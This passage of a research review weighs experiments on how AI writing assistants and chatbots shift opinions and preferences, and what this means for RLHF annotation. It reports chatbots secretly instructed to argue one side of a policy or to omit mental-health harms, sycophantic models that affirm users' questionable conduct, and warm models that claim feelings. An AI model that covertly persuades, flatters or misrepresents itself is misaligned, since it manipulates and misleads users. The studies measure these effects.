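Biased scanning fits well with Zaller and Feldman's account, in which an answer is an average of the considerations that a person has in mind. It also suggests why an assistant might have more influence than a list. Count each benefit of social media as +1 and each drawback as −1, and take someone who, left alone, would think of two of each. Their average is 0. If they read a list of two more benefits and then think of all four of their own points, the average becomes

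(4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33

Now suppose that the same two benefits appear on the screen when the person has thought of only one benefit and one drawback, and that they never get to the rest. The average is

(3 − 1)/4 = 0.5

The arguments are the same in both cases, but in the second they also replace some of the person's own. This could happen even to people who read the suggestions but accept none of them.

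Researchers could check this with a simple experiment in which half of the participants write down their own thoughts before the assistant starts. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on all these autocomplete studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after doing the same. Writing first should reduce the assistant's influence much more if the assistant works mainly by crowding out people's own ideas than if it works by telling them things they didn't know.

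### Could participants have been playing along?

Participants might have noticed the slant, guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Others may have guessed and kept quiet. But if that 14% had produced the whole shift, each of them would have had to move by around 1.5 standard deviations, which seems too much to attribute to a wish to please the researchers. Vaidis and colleagues excluded everyone who had worked out the purpose of their study and still found that writing an essay changed attitudes.

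A milder version of this worry is harder to answer. Someone who has just written five sentences in praise of social media may feel awkward about condemning it a few minutes later, whatever they actually believe. The unrelated survey questions make the link between the essay and the opinion questions less obvious, but the writer still remembers the essay. This pressure should be weakest for people who accepted none of the model's suggestions and wrote their own argument, so the reported shift in that group is useful evidence against this explanation.

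The slant was also much stronger than most people would encounter in an ordinary writing tool. Jakesch and colleagues made it strong on purpose, to learn whether such influence was possible at all. It is unclear how the effect would scale down. A model that favoured one side in 55% of its suggestions might have a proportionally small influence, or no detectable influence. But these participants used the assistant only once, for a few minutes, and a slight push in the same direction on millions of users would not average out as random error does.

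The choice of issue matters more for deciding whether people had a preference to begin with. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views about it. If an assistant can only move people on questions they haven't thought about, it may be helping them form an opinion rather than changing one. The 2026 experiments included the death penalty, a much harder case, but averaging it with fracking and genetically modified food could hide a difference. If people construct their opinions as they answer, the shift should be small on the death penalty and larger on fracking. Similar shifts on both, measured on a scale that allows for the strength of people's views, would suggest that the assistant also changes settled opinions.

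All of these experiments asked people for their opinions soon after they wrote, so the results don't show whether the shift in opinion lasts. Jakesch and colleagues expected it to be temporary.

### What the failed warnings mean

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help, as they often do against misinformation. In their second experiment, they told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

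Participants may have had no earlier opinion to return to, but several other explanations also fit the result. To correct for a bias, people have to believe that it affected them and have some idea by how much, and most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Even someone who had a settled opinion of 3 on the five-point scale could shift to 3.5 and stay there. If they hear that the assistant was biased but think they ignored it, they will still answer 3.5.

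A warning that a source is biased also doesn't show that its arguments are wrong. Someone persuaded that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment can learn that the assistant was biased and still find the argument sound. In that case, the person may have applied stable values to a new consideration.

The warnings' failure suggests that participants weren't deferring to the assistant as a neutral expert, since learning that it was biased should have made them less deferential. Deference had been a plausible explanation, because even among people whom the 2023 assistant contradicted, only 15% said it lacked expertise. The failure also counts against the idea that participants shifted to please the researchers, who had just told them the assistant was biased. Participants with that motive would presumably have tried to resist it.

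*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment with warnings, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right.

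The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the most detailed warning, the chatbot's perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right fell by 0.09. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and the data are compatible with a fall in belief of up to 0.20. Everyone in the experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so we cannot tell what share of its influence a reduction of that size would have removed. The safest conclusion is that the warnings did not help much.

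The baseline opinions in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues could be better evidence of participants' earlier views than the warnings are. Someone with no real opinion could still have given an answer weeks before, and the unaided group's stable average doesn't rule this out, because random answers average out. The test is whether each person in that group gave much the same answer both times. If they did, most of the people who used the assistant probably had opinions too, and the assistant shifted them. If unaided people's answers on fracking changed widely between the two surveys, a good part of the shift on fracking may have come from people who were forming an opinion for the first time.

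Researchers could also show people both their answers, explain how the assistant had been steering them and ask which one they want to keep. Some would probably stand by the new one. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers who had already composed their own paragraph preferred, in 63% of cases, an AI version that they had edited. About half the time, they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better. But they were choosing between two statements of a view, which is easier than admitting the view has changed.

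## Do the shifts last, and do they occur in ordinary use?

A shift that fades once people stop seeing the model's output probably left the old preference in place, whereas one that lasts for months is more likely to come from learning or a newly formed view. Duration is an imperfect test, partly because people also forget what they have learned.

The best follow-up data come from persuasion experiments, in which a chatbot argues for a position on a public issue. No labelling experiment seems to have removed the model's suggestions and asked the same annotators about the same items weeks later. The closest study is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people judged whether items were true or false over four weeks, with AI help on some items. Their unaided accuracy on new items declined, but this measures a skill rather than a preference.

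A persuasive conversation gives people several minutes of arguments to remember. If the effect of those arguments still fades, a suggested label, which offers only an answer, probably won't change an annotator's preferences for long.

### What remains after a month, and after ten

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss a political issue with a model that argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

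Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested persuasion on one policy, which would let undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. Some of the 5,198 participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the policy. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. When 3,412 participants answered again five weeks later, a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained, as did a little over half of the teacher's.

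*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared several leading models with human persuaders, who ranged from crowdworkers to champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants exchanged messages with a model or a human about one of ten UK policies, typically for 14 minutes. Of these participants, 2,782 rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten).

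| Exposure | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, ten UK issues | 1 month | 8.8 points of 100 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, wider range of issues | 1 month | 9.0 points of 100 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 200-word message written by GPT-4o | 1 month | 6.1 points of 100 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Claude conversation on college fees | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a 5-point scale | 0.21 | 57% |
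| Video of a teacher on college fees | 5 weeks | 0.35 on a 5-point scale | 0.20 | 56% |
| Conversation with a leading model | about 10 months | 12.9 points of 100 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | about 10 months | 7.3 points of 100 | 0.4 | 5% |

The 1.9 points that remained from the AI conversations (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) are probably not due to chance, but the 0.4 points that remained from the human conversations could be. The researchers did not register this follow-up in advance.

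They also tested behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had just talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

### Why most of the effect goes and some stays

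The effects don't seem to fade at a steady rate. An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would have only 0.01% left after ten months, since 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001. About 14% of the effect of the AI conversations remained, and the lower bound of the confidence interval is 3%. These figures come from different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. We can't tell from the averages whether nearly everyone kept a little of the shift or a few people changed their minds permanently.

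The added effect of conversation may fade fastest. In the one-month data from Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation initially moved people almost three points further than a written message did, but a month later the two effects were within 0.2 points of each other. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a similar pattern. An AI dialogue corrected false beliefs better than a textbook did at first, but lost much of its lead within two months. Getting a fluent answer to every doubt may make a case seem stronger during the conversation than it does later.

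Some of the immediate shift may also have been participants being polite. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared.

One effect may be an exception to this fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI conversation designed to make people reflect raised their intellectual humility, and that the effect was just as large two weeks later. But two weeks is a short time, and the confidence interval is consistent with a loss of about half the effect.

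Zaller and Feldman's account explains the fading without assuming that people had a settled preference and went back to it. On their account, a person's answer is an average of the considerations in mind at the time. The AI persuaders in the 2026 study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the study's conditions, persuaders who made more claims moved people further. A participant would have plenty of those claims to draw on that afternoon but few ten months later, when they would be drawing on the things they usually think about. The return of the old answer does show that something about the person is stable, but it may be a stock of familiar considerations from which they work out much the same answer each time, rather than a stored answer.

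### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to persuade them. People who use a chatbot at home mostly ask about other things. Records of home use are more realistic, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that they are not designed to show cause and effect.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) combined everyday use with random assignment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

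For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. For people who were neutral, the researchers randomly picked the side it would argue. It was told to bring up the policy only where relevant, such as in a conversation about jobs or money, and at most once, in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without this instruction. In the final survey, 632 of these 1,738 were assigned to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

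Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). The covert arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 person in 100, and the overt conversation shifted it by about 21 in 100.

The covert effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069, and it was statistically significant in a preregistered one-sided test. No effect appeared in the weekly surveys during the eight weeks, but they included only one question about basic income, compared with three in the final survey.

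The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations, about 0.14 would have been left after a month.

### Rare exposure and weak effects

The average of 0.034 includes many people who never saw the arguments. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to about 40% of the covert group, and only 44% saw an argument for its assigned side. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, when the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the group, they added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

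We can estimate the effect on people whom the arguments did reach by assuming that the secret instruction had no influence on anyone else. Among those who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so

effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The overt effect was about ten times the covert one, with rare exposure accounting for a factor of about two and weaker persuasion of the people reached for a factor of about five.

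The covert arguments were weaker for two obvious reasons. They were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in conversations that raised it, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People might also have read them weeks before the survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation.

Some of the data suggest that the shifts fade. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed people who'd had a conversation with an opening for basic income within a day of taking the final survey. The covert effect in this group was 0.099, almost three times the overall figure. For openings within a week, it was 0.059. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because they ran the analysis after seeing the results and because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others. Still, the pattern fits the follow-ups,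 in which a shift is largest just after exposure.

Having more persuasive conversations doesn't appear to have made people more persuaded. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third was no more persuaded. However, if the effect had risen in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

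The experiment probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade people than it would have in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and chose basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. On the other hand, participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more wary. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of just adding an instruction.

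Stronger or more frequent arguments might drive users away. Even with these brief insertions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### When people were asked to discuss the topic

In a side experiment on the same platform, the researchers largely avoided the problem of rare exposure by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot before the main experiment began. The chatbot covertly argued to one group that social media is good for mental health, and gave the other group a balanced account.

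The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on views of basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101, or 60% of the original. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks before falling to 0.03 by nine weeks, which could be due to chance. The co-writing experiment on social media found immediate shifts of about 0.2, but no one measured whether they lasted, so this decline is perhaps the best available guess at how long they would have.

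The effect differed across the five survey questions behind these averages. People who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and about 0.1 eight weeks later. Their overall judgment of whether social media does more good than harm for mental health became only 0.07 standard deviations more favorable, and that difference had almost disappeared within five weeks. The chatbot seems to have changed people's beliefs about the evidence more than their overall judgment. That looks like learning, or like being misled, since the chatbot was instructed to omit the harms. These results are exploratory because the researchers did not preregister the side experiment.

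### Do weakly held views move most?

One of the six tests for a missing preference is whether exposure moves people with weak views the most. Velez and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each person's original attitude was from the midpoint of the five-point scale.

The covert effect did not vary detectably with this distance, but it was so small that the check could hardly have found a difference. If the covert arguments had moved neutral people by 0.07 standard deviations and people at either end of the scale not at all, the effect would have fallen by 0.035 for each point of distance. The data do not rule this out, because they are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.06.

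The overt conversation is a better test because its effect was much larger. The effect was, if anything, smaller for people further from the midpoint, by 0.078 standard deviations per point, so someone at the end of the scale would have moved about 0.16 standard deviations less than someone in the middle. This pattern is in the predicted direction but not firmly established, since it is no longer statistically significant without the neutral participants. Even if it is real, people at the ends still moved a good deal, so the conversation can't have worked only by helping undecided people form an opinion.

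Distance from the midpoint is an imperfect measure of how firmly people hold a view, because someone can tick "strongly agree" about a policy they have barely considered. Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have fixed opinions about it. Their surveys asked about the policy repeatedly before the experiment. Comparing people whose answers stayed the same with people whose answers changed would better distinguish those who had a preference from those who didn't.

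Comparing issues is another way to test whether firmer views shift less. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which more than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100 and then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. These shifts are well below the nine points that GPT-4o achieved on UK policies, as we would expect if voters had firmer views about the candidates, but the shorter conversations and different country could also explain the gap.

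According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiment, about a third of the effect remained a month later. This is close to the 36% to 42% that remained for UK policies. People with firm views may therefore shift less, without the shift fading any faster.

Conspiracy theories are a harder case for the prediction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The journal *Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes problems with the public dataset and inconsistencies in how participants were screened, so the exact figures are uncertain.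 If the finding holds, good evidence can change firmly held beliefs for a long time. But these are beliefs about facts, so the finding doesn't show that a model could change someone's settled taste for sympathetic replies over practical ones.

These results only partly support the prediction. Weakly held views probably move further, but people with definite opinions move too, and their shifts don't seem to fade any faster.

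### From opinions to labels

Annotators get little protection from shifts fading or from exposure being rare, because an annotation tool that suggests labels can show one with every item. A persuasive chatbot, by contrast, reached fewer than half of its users in eight weeks because it could only attempt persuasion when a conversation offered an opportunity.

The tool also records each answer while the suggestion is still on the screen, when its influence is likely to be greatest. If an annotator's preferences shifted as they did in the ten-month study, the dataset would contain the full 12.9-point shift, even though only 1.9 points of it lasted. The label that a reward model learns from would stay the same even if the annotator's preference later recovered completely.

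Developers could take advantage of the fading by having annotators judge a sample of items again later, without the suggestions. A month might not be long enough. If labels behaved like opinions on UK policies, a suggestion that had raised the share choosing reply B by ten points would still raise it by about four points after a month.

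## Do preferences drift over repeated sessions with a model?

A chatbot can change what people want without arguing for anything. Someone who talks to a warm, chatty model every evening may enjoy it less by the twentieth evening, or may start to prefer it to a friend. Several teams have followed people over days or weeks to see whether their preferences drift.

Preferences could drift through habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. They could also drift because people learn what a chatbot is like, or because people's values change, so that they care more or less about a quality such as warmth.

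Ratings of a single chatbot can't always separate learning from a change in values, because a preference depends both on how much people care about a quality and on how much of it they think is there. A user may come to like a chatbot more because it turns out to be warmer than expected, or because the user now cares more about warmth. Telling these apart requires ratings of other chatbots, since a user who now cares more about warmth will like every warm chatbot more, while one who has learned something about a single chatbot may feel the same about the rest. Habituation lowers liking, but the old response usually returns after a break.

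### Twenty sessions with a warmer or colder model

The most detailed evidence on habituation comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Kirk and her colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, and tried to build a relationship with the user.

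The researchers did not put these personalities into written instructions, because users can often talk a model out of an instruction. Instead, they changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Using thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, they trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the activations:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

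The model was warmest with λ at 1 and coldest with λ at −1. When a simulated user asked for a change of manner midway through a test conversation, models with written personalities shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Participants therefore got a steady level of warmth all month. Other traits varied along with warmth, though, because the warmer versions also flattered users and agreed with them more.

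After every session, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. The warm versions lost about 0.17 points a session and the cold ones gained about 0.19, so between the first session and the last, the gap shrank by

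19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

People's growing liking for the cold versions therefore mattered as much as their declining liking for the warm ones. Habituation could explain both changes if people also mind a brusque manner less once they are used to it.

Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions did not drift apart. They differed by only 0.2 points on average over the month, which counts against the idea that participants were gradually learning which manner gave them better help. Participants also weren't just repeating the same score every day. The researchers had randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional topics and half to discuss politics, and helpfulness ratings in the emotional group fell by 0.28 points a session relative to the political group.

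The engagement ratings don't prove that anyone's preference for warm chatbots over cold ones had weakened. Each participant used only one version, so after a few weeks they may have been judging it against what they had come to expect. Someone could lower their rating of a warm chatbot from 70 to 65 and still choose it over a cold one every time. To test whether preferences had changed, participants would have needed to try another version at the end.

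### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested for a milder version of this split by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

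This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, even as people's enjoyment of the warm ones fell. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the question probably meant something different to them by then. The comparison between versions is better evidence because everyone faced the same ending. Sadness grew just under a point a week faster with the warm versions, but the difference only narrowly reached statistical significance.

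The researchers also looked for signs of wanting in how people behaved. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high after a month of sessions as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Overall, people with warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, some perhaps just out of politeness.

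A month of using a warm version also raised people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points compared with a cold version. Among people who had only one session, warmth made no detectable difference a month later. Because the question was about AI companionship in general, the increase could reflect a change in values, but people may also have learned that a chatbot can be good company. Some may have been misled, since the warm versions claimed to have feelings and their users came to believe somewhat more strongly that AI systems are conscious.

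Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, chance alone would put

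0.41 × 0.68 ≈ 28%

of people in that group. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, and the split between them was less common than chance would predict. The sorting also counts very small changes as rises or falls. Comparing the versions avoids both problems. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person ended up wanting the chatbot more and liking it less.

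Feeling attached to a chatbot may not lead people to use it much. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. Word games may be unusually hard to give up, and the chatbot was a different one, but few people seem to have wanted the chatbot enough to keep using it.

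### Listeners that people did not choose

Outside experiments, people who confide in chatbots have usually chosen to, so their later preference for chatbots may just be the one they started with. Suppose 65 out of 100 people prefer to confide in a chatbot rather than a human, and no conversation changes anyone's mind. If everyone gets the listener they want, all the chatbot's users will choose a chatbot again and nobody who talked to a human will, so exposure will seem to have a huge effect. If a coin toss assigns the listeners instead, about 65% of each group will prefer chatbots, both before and after the conversation. With random assignment, any gap between the groups that is larger than chance allows must therefore come from the conversations.

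*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with this design. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. They then discussed it for five minutes with a randomly assigned listener. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers instructed all listeners, human and AI, to be supportive, and participants knew which kind they had.

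After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose a chatbot over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared both among people who had first asked for a chatbot and among those who had asked for a human, so their initial preferences can't explain it.

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But their counts suggest that talking to a human changed preferences more. Among people who talked to a chatbot, the share choosing AI barely changed from about 68%. Among those who talked to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after were worded differently. Perhaps the second question made AI less appealing to everyone, and a good conversation with a chatbot offset that. Testing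 this would have required a third group that talked to nobody.

Learning about the listeners explains people's answers better than a change in values does. Before the conversations, people chose mainly according to which listener they expected to be more supportive and less judgmental. After talking to a chatbot, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human now rated the chatbot's support as highly as people who had asked for a chatbot did at the start. People who talked to a human found their listener 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected. With better information about the listeners, people could change their choice even if they valued support and acceptance as much as before.

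People's prior preference for a chatbot or a human affected how they experienced the conversation. Only those who had asked for a chatbot rated it clearly above the human listeners on empathy and enjoyment. Its replies scored as equally empathetic on an automated check whether or not people had wanted to talk to it.

### A month of personal or impersonal conversations

Participants in the two experiments chose again only minutes after a pleasant chat. The paper by Shi and colleagues also includes a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topics they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, with the option to pick both a chatbot and a human.

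| Conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of impersonal conversations did not make people prefer a chatbot for personal ones. If familiarity with ChatGPT were enough to shift preferences, this group's preferences should have shifted too. Learning explains the pattern more easily, because impersonal conversations give people little evidence of how ChatGPT responds to someone who is upset.

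The results for people who could discuss anything also suggest learning. Only about 10% of their conversations involved emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet their preference for AI rose almost as much. A few conversations may be enough to learn what a chatbot is like as a confidant. If attachment had grown with every personal conversation, the groups would have differed more. But people who could choose their topics may have confided in ChatGPT only when they were already open to it, which would make those few conversations more influential than average.

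On the study's first day, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the impersonal group already chose AI, a bigger gap than random assignment would usually produce. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing their lives with ChatGPT may have been more likely to leave the personal group. The analysis adjusts for the different starting points, but it can't fully correct for dropouts whose preferences might have changed differently.

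People's impressions of a chatbot can improve within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model once a day for five days. For some of them, the model personalised its advice using their earlier conversations or survey answers. Participants came to see the model as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, mainly because of repeated contact rather than personalisation. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, but the result is what we would expect if people were learning what the model could do.

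### Three weeks of flattery

A chatbot might also change what people expect from one another. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups each discussed personal dilemmas with a different version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the fourth had no chatbot. One version was sycophantic, affirming whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged the user's reasoning. Many of the dilemmas involved questionable behaviour, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so automatic approval could do some harm.

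People usually said they would rather take a personal problem to close friends and family than to the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. It was weaker from early on and did not clearly keep weakening, so the result looks more like a quick shift than a gradual drift.

Users of the sycophantic version did feel more understood by it as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version. In the earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood each week, and the decline was faster with warmer versions. The topics may explain the difference, since everyone in the sycophancy study discussed a personal dilemma, while half of the people in the earlier trial debated politics.

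Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent about as much time with other people, so they seem to have judged their relationships differently without withdrawing from them. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 40% of the effect on satisfaction. Users may have begun to compare their friends with something that always agreed with them, without changing how much they value being understood.

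The drop in satisfaction is small, and a comparison with the neutral chatbot can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. Some of the change in expectations may not take weeks. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and feel less need to discuss the problem further.

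Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 participants talk briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say it gave the most useful advice. In their follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people rated more sycophantic replies higher within a single sitting, even after allowing for length.

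These choices show that flattery appeals to people who are new to it, but not that weeks of exposure make people prefer it. Participants in the three-week study could not choose between versions. If the appeal of flattery fades as that of warmth did, fewer of them might have picked the sycophantic version at the end than at the beginning.

### Comparing the same outputs again

For RLHF, the most direct evidence of drift would come from people who compared the same pairs of outputs before and after weeks of using different models. No published experiment appears to have done this. In widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Ten people repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but they were free to use any model in between.

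The largest collection of repeated judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and see replies from two unnamed models. They can vote for either reply, call it a tie or mark both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that marked both replies as bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

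Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. If q_A and q_B are the quality of the two replies as the voter sees it, and r is the voter's standard for an acceptable reply, the voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Raising r leads to more rejections but doesn't change which reply is better, so the drift is in a standard rather than in a preference between replies. A reward model that learns only from the winners would not detect it, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Another analysis of Arena votes, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), found that the margin by which one model beat another in the first 50 votes closely matched the final margin after at least 200.

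Returning voters also became harsher, so the trend did not come only from new visitors replacing old ones. When voters judged the same two models more than a month apart, they became more likely to reject both, by about 2.3 points a month. They had usually entered a different prompt the second time, but controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty hardly changed the result.

The votes only weakly test whether exposure to better models raised people's standards. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so any effect of exposure must build up more slowly. The later people joined, the harsher they were on their first vote. They may have used better models elsewhere, which Arena does not record, or later visitors may have been different kinds of people. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would expose people to stronger or weaker AI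 and then have everyone judge the same saved pairs, with a follow-up later.

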